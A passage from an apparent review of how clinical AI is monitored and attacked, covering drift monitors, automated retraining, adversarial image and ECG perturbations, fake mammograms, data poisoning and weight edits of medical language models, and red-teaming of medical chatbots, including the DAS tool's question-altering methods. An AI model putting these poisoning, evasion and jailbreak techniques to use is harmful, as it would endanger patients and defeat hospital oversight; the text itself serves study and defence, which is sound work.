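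The internal monitor is more sensitive partly because it also responds to changes that can't affect the answer. Each model summarises an image as 1,024 numbers, h, and calculates its outputs, z, as

z = Wh + b

where W and b are fixed. If somebody adds a change δ to the summary and Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) + b = z, and the outputs stay exactly the same. With five outputs, there are 1,019 independent directions in which the summary can change without affecting them. Badea and colleagues made six changes of this kind. The internal monitor raised an alarm for all six, and the output monitor for none.

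The results on harm were mixed, so they don't clearly support having hospitals monitor outputs only. The average change in the predicted probabilities was the best guide to how much the Brier score worsened. This score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the actual outcome. The internal summary was a better guide to how much AUROC fell. Neither model met the study's accuracy standard on these X-rays, and the changes were artificial, so the ranking of the signals may not hold in a hospital. The experiment with the six harmless changes is more convincing because it doesn't depend on how good the models were.

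### FAMOS: three kinds of monitoring in two NHS trusts

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) combined checks on inputs, outputs and people in one system. They installed it at two large trusts in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) and used it to monitor two commercial chest X-ray tools. The system is federated, meaning it processes patient data inside each hospital and shares only summary results. Several of the authors work for Newton's Tree, which makes the system.

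The study used old X-rays, 898 from the first trust and 564 from the second, and had no effect on care. The team chose the images to include enough patients of each sex, age group and so on. Neither manufacturer updated its tool during the study, and the team introduced no faults. The results therefore show that the system can run in a hospital, but not how many faults it would catch. Its dashboard updated about 20 seconds after each image arrived.

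To check the inputs, Luis and colleagues used another AI model to convert each X-ray into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its appearance. They reduced each embedding to 27 scores, then calculated how unusual the image was with Hotelling's T²:

T² = (x − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x̄)

Here x is the image's list of scores, x̄ is the average list, and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how the scores vary together. The formula uses the inverse of S, so a deviation counts for more if images rarely vary in that way.

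At the first trust, 78 of the 898 images (8.7%) exceeded the limit. This is weak evidence for or against drift, because the team set the limit from the same 898 images, near the value that 10% of them exceed. The method would have flagged a little under 10% of almost any batch.

Luis and colleagues report that 90% of the 78 flagged images had real quality issues, but they give causes for only 66, or 85%. Of those 66, 43 had poor patient positioning, 16 showed implants or medical devices, and 12 had image artefacts, with some images in more than one category. They don't explain what happened to the other 12 flagged images. Even so, the method clearly found many images that a radiographer might want to retake. The team did not test whether the AI tools made more mistakes on them.

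The team monitored the outputs with CUSUM charts, adjusted for age and sex, which tested whether the odds of each finding had doubled or halved. These are fairly large changes. Doubling the odds of a finding that a tool normally reports in 10% of patients would raise that rate to about 18%. Most findings stayed stable. The charts signaled changes in three of the first tool's findings. It reported one type of lung opacity more often than expected and two abnormalities of the aorta less often. The second tool reported masses in the mediastinum more often than expected.

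All four signals may be false alarms. Each chart had about a 5% chance of producing one, there were two charts per finding, and the team did not correct for the number of charts. If the two tools reported 40 findings between them, there would be 80 charts and about four expected false alarms. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance, but they couldn't check this without ground truth.

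These results all come from the first trust. The platform kept the raw data for input and output monitoring for only 30 days, and the second trust's data had expired before the team extracted them. The paper calls this an important operational finding and recommends longer retention. Longer retention would matter even more after a suspected attack, because with a 30-day limit, a hospital that became suspicious six weeks after the interference began could no longer re-examine the raw data from its first days.

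### Did the radiologists trust the AI too much?

FAMOS also tracked how often readers agreed with the AI. Four readers at each trust reviewed 180 X-rays over ten sessions in three months and accepted or rejected the AI's output for each one. They could accept it only if they agreed with every finding.

At the first trust, agreement with the AI started at about 72% and showed no consistent trend. At the second, it rose from a model-estimated 71% or so in the first session to 83% in the last. This trend was statistically significant (p = 0.02), although one reader agreed with the AI increasingly often and another less often over time. None of the eight readers crossed the control limits on their individual CUSUM charts.

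In the abstract, the team describes the rise as "suggesting evolving automation bias", but in the paper itself they say that the study can't separate automation bias from justified trust. Agreeing with the AI more would have been justified if readers had learned that it was usually right about findings they had doubted. The team also did not balance the sessions for difficulty, so some may have been harder than others.

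The two groups also worked under different conditions. Readers at the first trust were experienced reporting radiographers with time set aside for the reviews, while those at the second were senior trainee radiologists who fitted the reviews around clinical and on-call work. Tired or busy readers may accept more of the AI's output, but four readers at each trust are too few to show that this was the cause.

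A hospital could separate the two explanations by including cases in which it knows the AI is wrong. If readers accepted more and more of the wrong outputs, that would be evidence of automation bias.

### Checking each brain scan with five more models

The FAMOS charts need many cases to detect a change, but the brain-bleed monitor that Stanford HAI describes can give a warning about a single scan. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes the monitor's five models, which were trained on 18,370 public CT scans. The monitor counts how many of these models agree with a commercial tool. It requires no information about how the commercial tool works, which manufacturers seldom reveal.

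The team tested the monitor on 2,919 scans from Stanford, 45% of which showed bleeding. The table gives the results for a commercial tool cleared by the FDA.

| | Commercial tool correct | Commercial tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The tool was wrong in 35% of the cases where at least one model disagreed, compared with 9% where all five agreed, so disagreement was a useful warning sign. All five models usually agreed on large bleeds and clearly normal brains, but there was often disagreement on small bleeds, tumours and calcium deposits.

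The 138 unanimous mistakes are the main weakness. The paper's breakdown implies that 117 of them were bleeds that all six models missed. The commercial tool missed 532 bleeds in total, so the monitor would have given false reassurance about roughly a fifth of those. Fang and colleagues warn that unanimous mistakes could increase the risk of misdiagnosis. The risk would be greater if the models had learned from the same scans, and the team doesn't know whether the manufacturer also used the public dataset.

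Disagreement also didn't always lead to a warning. When the commercial tool reported no bleeding, the monitor advised lower confidence only if all five models disagreed with it. Warning when fewer models disagreed would have caught more of the missed bleeds, but radiologists would have had to recheck many more normal scans.

The value of the warnings depends on how common bleeding is. Fang and colleagues calculated it by assuming that a radiologist who rechecks a scan is always right. When 30% of scans showed bleeding, rechecking the doubtful negative results improved accuracy by 3.4%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. When 5% showed bleeding, close to the 6.5% they measured in Stanford's emergency department, accuracy improved by only 0.4%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. Rechecking doubtful positive results was worthwhile at every level they tested, because the tool's positive results are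 more often wrong when bleeding is rare.

The monitor measures little besides uncertainty about the answer, but flawed input data and poor image quality can also make a tool fail, as Fang, Cheuy and colleagues note in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*. A hospital would also need labelled scans to train a separate set of models for each disease. In the Stanford experiments, four or five models worked best, and the benefit of extra training scans levelled off at around 10,000.

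### Retraining a model automatically

A monitor can also trigger model updates. Subasri and colleagues simulated this with their hospital records, updating the mortality model whenever the monitor detected a shift. The updates significantly improved the model's performance during the pandemic.

*ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025) uses a language model to automate both the monitoring and the retraining of imaging models. A user can ask in ordinary English whether a model still works. The system then compares the model's results on new images with its original test results, and retrains it if any measure has fallen by more than 5%. It can wait for a person's approval or do everything itself.

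To stop the model from forgetting what it already knows, the system adds a penalty for changing it too much:

L_total = L_task + λ Σᵢ ‖θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ‖₂

L_task measures the model's errors on the new data, θ is the model's current parameters, and θ₀ is its original parameters. A larger λ keeps θ closer to θ₀. The experiment did not measure how much the retrained models had forgotten.

Tzanis and Klontzas tested 18 models on five public datasets, and the system retrained eight of them. Among the X-ray models, one that detects enlarged hearts improved the most. Its accuracy had fallen from 83.2% to 74.1%, and retraining raised it to 82.8%. The new images in this dataset came from a later period, so real drift may have caused the fall.

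But six of the eight retrained models came from the other four datasets, where the new images were a random share of the same data, so nothing had changed. The system was responding to chance or to a fault in the model. For example, it retrained a brain-tumour model whose accuracy had gone from 96.5% to 96.1%, because two of its many other measures had fallen by slightly more than 5%. It also retrained a COVID-19 model whose accuracy had fallen from 91.5% to 60.0%. That fall is too large to be chance, and drift can't explain it because three other models scored above 93% on the same images. Retraining fixed the problem, but a hospital would want to know why the model had failed before using it again.

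The system also needs the correct answer for every new image. Tzanis and Klontzas suggest extracting the answers from radiology reports. If the AI has already filled in part of the report, as in Mainz, the model would be trained partly on its own output.

Daouk, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Robust by Design*, deliberately train a model on its own output. The model examines images of glomeruli, the kidney's filters, from patients with lupus and classifies whether they show a type of damage called proliferative. A new image can enter the training data if it resembles the existing images and the model is confident about it. The team measures confidence by predictive entropy, which is close to zero when the model gives almost all the probability to one answer. The entropy must be below about 0.247, a limit chosen to separate the model's correct answers from its mistakes on test images. The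 system then adds the image, labelled with the model's answer, and retrains the model. It keeps the new version if no performance measure on a fixed test set has fallen by more than 5%.

The team tried this with five images, adding one at a time. Overall accuracy stayed at about 89%, but sensitivity fell in all five trials, from about 62.6% to between 59.9% and 61.1%. One image among thousands is unlikely to have caused this, so the retraining itself may have made the model less likely to report damage. Every version passed the 5% rule. If a hospital compared each new version only with the previous one, five falls as large as the worst would lower sensitivity to about 50% without breaking the rule.

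The experiment couldn't test the claim by Daouk and colleagues that their framework prevents performance from degrading, because the five images came from the same dataset as the training images and there was no drift to correct. The rules for choosing images would also make it hard for the system to adapt to real drift. After a hospital changed its staining method or scanner, the system would tend to reject the new images as unfamiliar. Daouk and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that people could review the unusual cases.

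### If somebody has tampered with the new data

These retraining systems are designed on the assumption that new data may be noisy or unusual but have not been deliberately falsified. ReclAIm uses the labels to detect when a model has got worse, to retrain it, and to check the result. Someone who could change the labels could make a good model appear to fail, which would trigger retraining on the false labels. If the labels used for the final check were false in the same way, the damaged model would appear to have recovered.

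The kidney system doesn't take labels from outside, so an attacker can't falsify them directly. But an attacker could alter an image so that the model confidently gives the wrong answer. If the image still looked ordinary, it would pass both tests and enter the training data with a false label. This is a form of data poisoning, which researchers have tested in separate experiments.

The fixed test set gives some protection, because an update that made the model worse at ordinary cases would probably fail the check. The published percentages imply that the set contains 257 images with proliferative damage, of which the original model detected 161. A new version could miss eight more of these images and still pass. It could also pass while missing every case with some rare feature, if the test set had no examples of it, and an attacker who wanted to harm particular patients would look for such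 a feature.

The Toronto mortality model learns from deaths in hospital, which are much harder to falsify than image labels. Its inputs are easier to change, though, and a series of false blood results could trigger an update and become part of the training data.

Tzanis and Klontzas want people to approve updates and examine the retrained model's performance. That would stop some bad updates, but a reviewer who sees only the accuracy figures cannot tell whether the labels behind them are genuine. To check that, the hospital would need a record of where each image and label came from and who changed it.

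## Experiments on detecting deliberate manipulation

Researchers studying deliberate manipulation instead of drift have to act as both attacker and defender, so their results depend partly on how much they assume the attacker knows. Attacks are easier to design with a copy of the hospital's model, and easier to hide if the attacker knows about the detector.

### Why a small change can flip the answer

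Imagine a very simple model that multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and reports disease if the total is above zero. The image has n pixels, every weight has the same size w (some are positive and some negative), and someone makes each pixel brighter or darker by a small amount ε. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out, and the total typically moves by about

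εw√n

If the person chooses each change so that it pushes the total the same way, nothing cancels out, and the total moves by

εwn

A coordinated change to an image's n pixels shifts the model's output √n times as far as random noise of the same strength. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for AI models, √n is 224. A coordinated change too faint to see can therefore flip the model's answer, while equally strong random noise has almost no effect.

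Real clinical models are far more complicated, but they have a similar weakness. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, favour the explanation that models learn statistical patterns in the training data that mean nothing to a doctor but often occur together with a particular diagnosis. Models learn these patterns along with the real signs of disease because training rewards correct answers whatever patterns the model uses. An attacker can then change the meaningless patterns and leave the signs of disease alone.

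Keeping a model secret is weak protection because models trained for the same task tend to learn the same patterns, so an alteration designed for one model often works on others.

### One faint pattern against seven pathology models

In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how many models a single alteration could fool. Pathology foundation models are large networks that summarise images of tissue as lists of numbers, which smaller programs use for tasks such as recognising a tumour. The team used one such model, UNI2-h, to compute a faint pattern, then added it to every test image. The attack assumed full access to UNI2-h but no access to the internal workings of six other models.

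The task was to sort images into nine types of tissue, so guessing would have been right about 11% of the time. The pattern cut UNI2-h's accuracy from 97.4% to 12.3%. Among the models the attacker could not access, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 25.5% for Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% for Prov-GigaPath. The altered images looked almost identical to the originals, and random noise of the same strength had very little effect.

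If an attacker did this to every image, the hospital would soon notice that the tool had stopped working. An attack on selected images would be harder to notice. When the team made patterns for particular images, UNI2-h got all of those images wrong, but the same patterns hardly affected its accuracy on other images, which stayed at 95%.

The damage was also smaller in a test closer to clinical use. The accuracy of SlideChat, an assistant that answers questions about a whole slide, fell from 54.2% to 49.1%, even though the team had designed this version of the pattern for the assistant's own image model. Its accuracy on questions about oestrogen receptors, which guide breast cancer treatment, fell more, from 79.3% to 60.6%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the damage accumulates across a slide. The overall figures fit better with the damage being diluted when many small images are combined,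 although the tasks are too different to compare directly.

Neither of the two defences tested on the models worked well. Blurring the images removed most of the harm, but it also removed detail needed for diagnosis, and it stopped working once the attacker allowed for it. The other defence gave each model extra trained inputs, called robustness tokens. It raised UNI2-h's accuracy under attack only from 12.3% to 14.4%, and it lowered Prov-GigaPath's from 48.7% to 10.0%.

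Detecting the pattern was much easier than resisting it. The team trained two networks to distinguish altered images from clean ones:

| Detector | Altered images caught | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 99.66% | 1.31% |
| Larger network | 99.78% | 0.48% |

In the hypothetical hospital, an attacker targets two patients a month among 4,000 scans. If the attacker altered those patients' scans, the larger network would probably catch both in the first month, whereas the statistical test on sensitivity needed 35 months. The network would also flag about 19 clean scans a month, so roughly one alarm in 11 would be real.

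Results are likely to be worse in practice because the experiment used small tiles, about a tenth of a millimetre across, and a slide contains thousands of them. At a false-alarm rate of 0.48%, a clean slide with 5,000 tiles would set off about 24 alarms. That slide would be easy to distinguish from one where nearly every tile carries the pattern, but much harder to distinguish from one where the attacker had altered only a few tiles.

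The detectors had also learned to recognise this kind of pattern. Detectors that do well against familiar alterations generally do much worse when an attacker knows about the detectors and designs alterations to evade them.

### Where to look, and what to do after an alarm

Wang and colleagues list the places where someone could add such a pattern, including the slide scanner, the transfer to the hospital's archives, cloud storage, and the web portals people use to send slides for a second opinion. They also raise the possibility that someone could build a pattern into glass slides or coverslips during manufacture, so that the scanner would photograph it along with the tissue.

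One proposal is to check stored images before a pathologist uses them. After an alarm, the hospital would rescan the glass slide. If the new scan is clean, the fault is probably in the digital system. If the new scan also raises an alarm, the hospital would scan a reference slide it knows is clean. If that scan raises an alarm too, the fault is probably in the scanner. Otherwise, it is probably in the patient's slide. Meanwhile, a pathologist would make the diagnosis without the AI.

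The procedure doesn't need ground truth, and rescanning a slide does the patient no harm. But the procedure has no step for deciding that an alarm was false. If a false alarm disappears on rescanning, the hospital will suspect its network. If unusual tissue causes the alarm both times, the hospital will suspect tampering with the slide. With ten false alarms for every real one, most investigations would blame something that was working properly. The hospital could reduce this problem by recording how often clean slides fail each step before relying on the results.

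### Sending doubtful heart recordings to a doctor

Wiedeman and Wang used a group of models that could identify doubtful answers, whatever the cause, and refer them to a doctor, instead of training a detector to recognise tampering. Their models look for abnormal heart rhythms in electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity.

The measure of doubt depends on disagreement:

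I = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ)

K is the number of models, pₖ is the set of probabilities that model k gives to the possible diagnoses, and p̄ is the average of these sets. H is entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more spread out. With two models and two possible diagnoses, I is about 0.53 bits if one model gives 90% to the first diagnosis and the other gives 90% to the second. If both give 90% to the same diagnosis, I is zero, even if that diagnosis is wrong.

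If an alteration causes every model to make the same error, the models still agree, so the error isn't flagged as uncertain. This was also the main weakness of the brain-bleed monitor. To make such shared errors less likely, Wiedeman and Wang gave the models different frequency bands of the signal and penalised them for learning similar features.

They then altered the recordings, assuming an attacker with full access to every model in the group. Some of the alterations were smooth enough to look like natural heart activity. The table gives results for smooth alterations of moderate strength, which made each of the four groups of models wrong more than 90% of the time.

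| Recordings | Models | Wrong answers marked doubtful (altered recordings) | Correct answers marked doubtful (unaltered recordings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lead | Ordinary group | 17% | 5% |
| Single-lead | Diversified group | 67% | 9% |
| 12-lead | Ordinary group | 31% | 10% |
| 12-lead | Diversified group | 69% | 20% |

(The percentages are averages over all possible thresholds for calling an answer doubtful. The last column is a calculation from the published accuracy and uncertainty scores.)

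Making the models more different from one another clearly helped, but about a third of the wrong answers still looked certain. It also created more work for doctors, because the diversified group would send them about 230 of every 1,000 ordinary 12-lead recordings. Some of that work is useful, since the models would have been wrong on roughly 70 of those 230 even without an attack.

Training the models on altered signals, the best-known defence, made them harder to fool. But on 12-lead recordings it cut accuracy for ordinary patients from 80% to 58%. If attacks are rare, the defence would harm far more patients than it protected.

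Wiedeman and Wang also simulated a service in which doctors read the most doubtful recordings and the models handled the rest. The diversified group of models left fewer mistakes than the ordinary group when an attacker had altered half of the recordings. A hospital is likely to face a far smaller share of altered recordings, and the simulation assumed that doctors never make mistakes.

It also assumed that the doctors were honest. Wiedeman and Wang point out that some clinics already choose unnecessary diagnoses to increase their income, and that altered signals could help them justify this to an insurer. Referring doubtful cases to a doctor gives no protection if the doctor's own clinic altered the recording, so the insurer would need to check the recordings itself.

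### Can radiologists recognise a fake mammogram?

The pathology and ECG defences both ultimately rely on a doctor. This makes sense for invisible alterations, because the real signs of disease are still there, and a doctor who reads the image or ECG without relying on the AI can still make the right diagnosis. It does not protect against an attacker who adds or removes the signs of disease, as researchers had already done with CT scans in 2019.

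*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) reports an early experiment of this kind. The researchers used image-generating AI to insert signs of cancer into normal mammograms and remove them from others. They assumed that the attacker had a large collection of mammograms from the same medical centre as the diagnostic model's training images.

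The diagnostic model had classified 363 of the original test images correctly. Its classification changed for 251 (69.1%) of the altered versions. Removing a cancer from the image changed the classification in 42 of 44 cases, and inserting one changed it in 209 of 319.

This figure is better evidence of how realistic the fakes were than of a weakness in the model. Once somebody has removed a cancer from an image, "no cancer" correctly describes the image. A better diagnostic model would give the same answer, so the hospital needs a way to detect altered images.

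Five breast radiologists looked at 436 images, half of them fake, and said whether each was real. They then studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its fake version and the difference between them, and repeated the test with new images.

| Reader's experience | Fakes recognised: before, after training | Real images not accepted as real: before, after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29%, 30% | 6%, 15% |
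| 13 years | 51%, 65% | 35%, 51% |
| 12 years | 35%, 51% | 0%, 3% |
| 7 years | 71%, 70% | 6%, 5% |
| Under 1 year | 44%, 27% | 39%, 35% |

(The last column includes a few images that readers were unsure about.)

Only the radiologist with 12 years' experience clearly benefited from the training with little or no downside, although Zhou and colleagues conclude that all four of the more experienced readers did. The radiologist with 13 years' experience recognised more fakes afterwards but also rejected half of the real images, which suggests that she had become more suspicious without getting better at telling real images from fakes. After the training, the least experienced reader rejected real images more often than fakes.

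The team also suggests that hospitals could tolerate some false alarms because checking them takes few resources. That might be reasonable if half of all mammograms were fake, but if one in 1,000 were, even the reader who recognised 71% of the fakes would reject more than 80 real images for each fake she caught. She would also have to keep looking for fakes during ordinary work, without being told to expect any.

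These results are now five years old, and image generators have improved since. Zhou and colleagues had already found that fakes were harder to recognise at higher resolution. The automated pathology detectors of 2026 have much better detection and false-alarm rates, but they are designed to find a faint added pattern and may miss a realistic fake tumour. A hospital could instead have each scanner digitally sign its images. Any later change to the file would invalidate the signature, however realistic the change looked.

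### Poisoned models that pass their tests

An attacker who poisons the training data may never touch the patient's own scan, so a signature on that scan gives no protection.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024), Kulkarni and colleagues used false training labels to make imaging models miss disease in a chosen group of patients. Overall performance measures did not reveal the problem. This can happen because a small group has little effect on the overall figure. Suppose a model detects disease in 90% of the patients who have it, and manipulation lowers this to 45% in a group that makes up 5% of those patients. Overall sensitivity falls only to 87.75%.

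Kulkarni and colleagues tested performance measures, not a detector with an alarm threshold, so their experiment has no false-alarm rate. Testing each group separately could reveal the fault, if the hospital records the characteristic that the attacker chose and has enough patients who share it. Waiting for performance to change would not reveal the fault, because the baseline already includes it.

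Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, studied language models trained on text from the web. An attacker needs only a way to get false medical text into the training data, not access to the model or to a hospital. The team added false text on some medical topics and left others alone for comparison.

The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, harmful answers to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. A benchmark can detect this kind of poisoning only if enough of its questions concern the poisoned topics. If five questions in 1,000 do, and the model gets all five wrong, its score falls by at most half a percentage point.

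Alber and colleagues had more success with a check on the model's answers. They compared the medical claims in each answer with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers. About 80% of its flags were correct. (The review gives 81.3%, but the F1 score of 85.7% that it also reports implies 80.3%.)

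A smaller share of flags would be correct in a hospital where harmful answers were rare. If half of the answers in the test were harmful, the check must have flagged about 22% of the harmless ones. If the error rates stayed the same but only 5% of answers were harmful, about 18% of flags would be correct.

Even so, this is one of the more promising results for monitoring. The check works on single answers without ground truth, regardless of how the attacker corrupted the model. But it can only find false claims about relationships that the database covers. It would miss a drug allergy that a poisoned assistant left out of a summary, because an omission gives it no claim to look up.

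An attacker with access to the finished model can change it directly. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers altered 1.1% of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to plant false biomedical facts. They confirmed the effect on 1,025 such facts, and the model still performed as well on other biomedical tasks. Performance tests could easily miss such a change, but a hospital could detect it by comparing the model file with the manufacturer's original. This comparison would not reveal poisoned training data, because the manufacturer's original would have the same fault.

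### How much is known about poisoning in hospitals

Abtahi and colleagues combine results from 41 studies with their own hypothetical scenarios to estimate how many false examples an attacker needs to poison a model, and how long the poisoned model would stay in use before anyone noticed. Their summary sometimes presents the two kinds of evidence together, so it helps to separate them.

| Claim | Basis |
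|---|---|
| 100 to 500 poisoned samples can corrupt a model | Laboratory measurements in the cited studies, mostly on general benchmarks |
| Attacks usually succeed at least 60% of the time | Laboratory measurements of how often a planted trigger works |
| The number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data | Experiments on language models, extended by argument to medical imaging |
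| Detection takes 6 to 12 months or longer | Expert judgement |
| One compromised supplier could affect 50 to 200 institutions | Hypothetical scenario |
| Disagreement between different models would reveal poisoning | Untested proposal |

The sample counts have the best support, but that support is uneven. The paper gives a range of 200 to 400 samples for vision transformers, a type of image model, and cites a 2018 study. Researchers introduced vision transformers in 2020, so that study can't have tested them.

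The counts also come from attacks that use a trigger, an unusual mark or phrase that makes a poisoned model misbehave whenever it appears. Clean training data contain few or no examples of the trigger, so adding more clean data does little to correct what the model has learned about it. As a result, 250 poisoned samples could plausibly be enough in a very large dataset.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to the paper's radiology scenario, in which 250 to 300 poisoned images among a million make a model miss pneumonia in one demographic group. Suppose 5% of the images come from that group and 10% of those show pneumonia. The model would learn from about 5,000 correct examples of the cases the attacker wants it to miss, or up to 20 for every false one. The trigger experiments don't show that the false examples would outweigh the correct ones. An attacker could add a trigger to the group's images,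 but would then have to add it to future patients' scans too.

Abtahi and colleagues also argue that poisoned samples would be "entirely invisible to statistical anomaly detection". In their example, one of 50 hospitals contributes 250 poisoned samples along with 20,000 genuine ones. The poisoned samples are only 0.025% of the combined data, so a random audit of 100 images from the whole dataset would have about a 2% chance of including one. But they are more than 1% of that hospital's data, so an audit of 100 images from each hospital would have about a 70% chance of including at least one, though the auditor would still have to recognise it. Auditing each hospital separately requires the same record of origins that safe retraining needs.

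Abtahi and colleagues list the detection times among the empirical results in their summary of findings, although they describe them as judgements in their methods. They called the range "observed" in the preprint, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (2025), but write "we estimate" in the published abstract. They rate their confidence as medium for five of the eight scenarios and low for the other three. None is rated high, which would require direct support from studies relevant to healthcare.

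In one of the low-rated scenarios, 200 to 500 people visit clinics with scripted medical histories. AI note-takers record the histories as genuine, and the false records later become training data. Recruiting the visitors would cost an estimated $20,000 to $200,000. The scenario is useful for planning because it describes an attack that needs no break-in and that privacy law makes harder to investigate, but it is not evidence that the attack would work.

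As a defence, the paper proposes running several different models together and checking whether their disagreement rises in one group of patients. This could help if the attacker had poisoned only one supplier's data. It might work less well if the models shared training data or a foundation model. Nobody yet knows how many false alarms it would cause.

### Small changes in a feedback loop

Most of these experiments test one model on its own. In a clinic, one program's output often becomes another's input, so a small error can grow. *Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, describes a simulation of five linked administrative AI steps in primary care, including documentation and coding, which uses 1,000 synthetic patients and runs each attack scenario 100 times.

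A single 10% change without feedback produced a total error of 0.39 on the simulation's scale, compared with 0.31 for accidental drift. The preprint calls this indistinguishable from noise in practice. A 1% change that continued through 100 feedback cycles produced a total error of 2.94, more than nine times that of accidental drift.

The slow attack probably has the larger effect because its changes compound. A quantity that grows by 1% in each of 100 cycles ends up 2.7 times as large. But the slow attacker interferes 100 times and the other only once, so the attacks aren't of equal size. The simulation is a good reason to test persistent attacks, but it can't show how large the errors would be in a real clinic, where staff might correct some of them.

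An attacker who keeps the miss rate just above normal can stay hidden for years, but if the error in a slow attack like this keeps growing, it should eventually cross the limit on a control chart. To detect it, the hospital would have to compare results with a fixed baseline instead of the previous month's, as with retrained models. The number of patients harmed would depend on how early the alarm came.

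The preprint raises the question of whether a monitor could distinguish an attack from accidental drift, but its headline results include no detection rate, false-alarm rate or delay. It is also the only one of these seven experiments that ran over time. The other six tested a detector, a group of readers or a performance measure on a fixed set of cases, where the scanner never changes and the attacker can't try something else after being caught. A pathology detector that wrongly flags 0.48% of clean images could flag many more after the hospital changes its tissue stain, and the staff would have to work out whether the cause was drift or an attack.

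## Adversarial tests of medical models

Researchers can look for weaknesses in a medical language model before an attacker does. Most published exercises are model-level tests, in which testers send the model difficult or misleading questions and count the unsafe answers.

### How an exercise runs

A hospital testing a chatbot that answers questions about medicines first chooses the harms it cares about, such as advice to take a drug that damages a fetus, and decides what counts as a failure. *The PIEE Cycle* (Trabilsy, Prabha and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the Mayo Clinic, also advises listing the model's known defences and weaknesses at this stage.

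The testers then write the cases or have a program generate them. They might add irrelevant details to a question or claim to be a senior doctor. Each altered case needs an unaltered version for comparison, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the alteration caused the failure. In one of the guide's examples, a surgeon, a trainee and a medical student ask a chatbot different questions about the same patient with poorly controlled diabetes. The chatbot defers more to the surgeon than to the trainee, but this may be because their questions differ rather than because of their rank.

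Next, the testers send the cases to the model and record its exact version and settings. They should send each case several times because the model's answers to the same question may vary.

The last step is scoring the answers. Having doctors do this is slow and expensive, so large tests often use another language model as the judge. The testers then need to compare a sample of the judge's scores with doctors' scores, and check how often the doctors agree with each other.

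Trabilsy and colleagues recommend repeating the whole cycle as models and clinical guidelines change. They had not yet validated their procedure when they published it, but other teams have carried out similar exercises.

### Eighty people and 376 prompts

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop at Stanford University where 80 participants worked in teams, each with at least one doctor and one computing specialist. The teams wrote 376 prompts for tasks such as summarising a patient's notes or suggesting a treatment. Six medical students later reviewed the answers for problems with safety, privacy, accuracy and bias. Two students checked each answer, and a third settled disagreements.

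Of the 1,504 answers from four versions of ChatGPT, 303 (20.1%) were inappropriate. GPT-3.5 gave 97 of these, GPT-4 gave 62, GPT-4 with internet access gave 67, and the newer GPT-4o gave 77. About half of the inappropriate answers contained false information.

The results also show why hospitals should retest a model after every update. GPT-3.5 answered 279 of the 376 prompts appropriately, but at least one later version answered 81 of those 279 (29%) inappropriately. Chang and colleagues report this as 21.5% because they divide by all 376 prompts. A hospital that relied on its old test results, or on the new version's better average, would have missed these failures.

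The updates may not have caused all 81 failures, because each version answered each prompt only once. If every version had a 10% chance of answering a prompt inappropriately, at least one of three later versions would do so 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). To measure the effect of an update, testers would have to run each prompt several times on both the old and the new version.

The organisers asked participants not to use adversarial commands that nobody would use in real medical care. The 20.1% therefore describes difficult but ordinary use, and a determined attacker would probably get a higher rate. The workshop found one weakness that would help an attacker. The models usually advised against leaving a patient's medical information in a public place, but when a participant asked for a letter to leave in such a place, the models wrote it without a warning.

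### An automated attacker

A program can try far more variations than people in a workshop can. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) describe DAS (Dynamic, Automatic and Systematic red-teaming), which uses language models to alter questions and judge many of the answers. They tested 15 models in four domains and a sixteenth for robustness only. The table gives the main results, which also appear in the journal version, *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (2026).

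| Domain | Starting cases | What DAS changes | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness: exam questions | 100 questions that the model had answered correctly | Up to five rounds of alterations | 94% (median) |
| Robustness: open questions | 192 cases, given to the six best models | One misleading alteration | 76% |
| Privacy | 81 requests that would break privacy law | Nothing at first, then four kinds of disguise | 86% at first, 91% after the disguises |
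| Bias | 415 multiple-choice questions | The patient's identity, language or mood, or one added sentence that favours another answer | 81% for the added sentence, about 24% for each of the others |
| Hallucination (false or invented content) | 131 prompts that had misled older models | Nothing | 74% |

DAS has six tools for altering the exam questions. It can reverse a question, replace the correct option with "none of the options are correct", add more wrong options, insert irrelevant details, add a misleading hint or make a measurement physically impossible. After each answer, an attacking model reviews the conversation and chooses one or more tools for the next attempt. It starts again from the original question each time, so that the altered version doesn't drift too far from it, and stops as soon as the tested model gets an answer wrong.

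The median score on the original exam questions was 86%, and it fell to 80% when the instructions said that more than one option could be correct. Under attack, 94% of correct answers then failed, so a typical model would have gone from about 80 correct answers in 100 to about five. Even the most robust model, o4-mini, failed on 69% of the questions it had answered correctly.

DAS counts a failure if any of its attempts succeeds, so the 94% figure doesn't mean that a chatbot would give wrong answers to 94% of patients. Reversing the question worked about 60% of the time on average, and three independent attempts with that success rate would break 94% of answers (1 − 0.4³). Doctors who checked a sample also found that 14% of the questions with extra options had become invalid.

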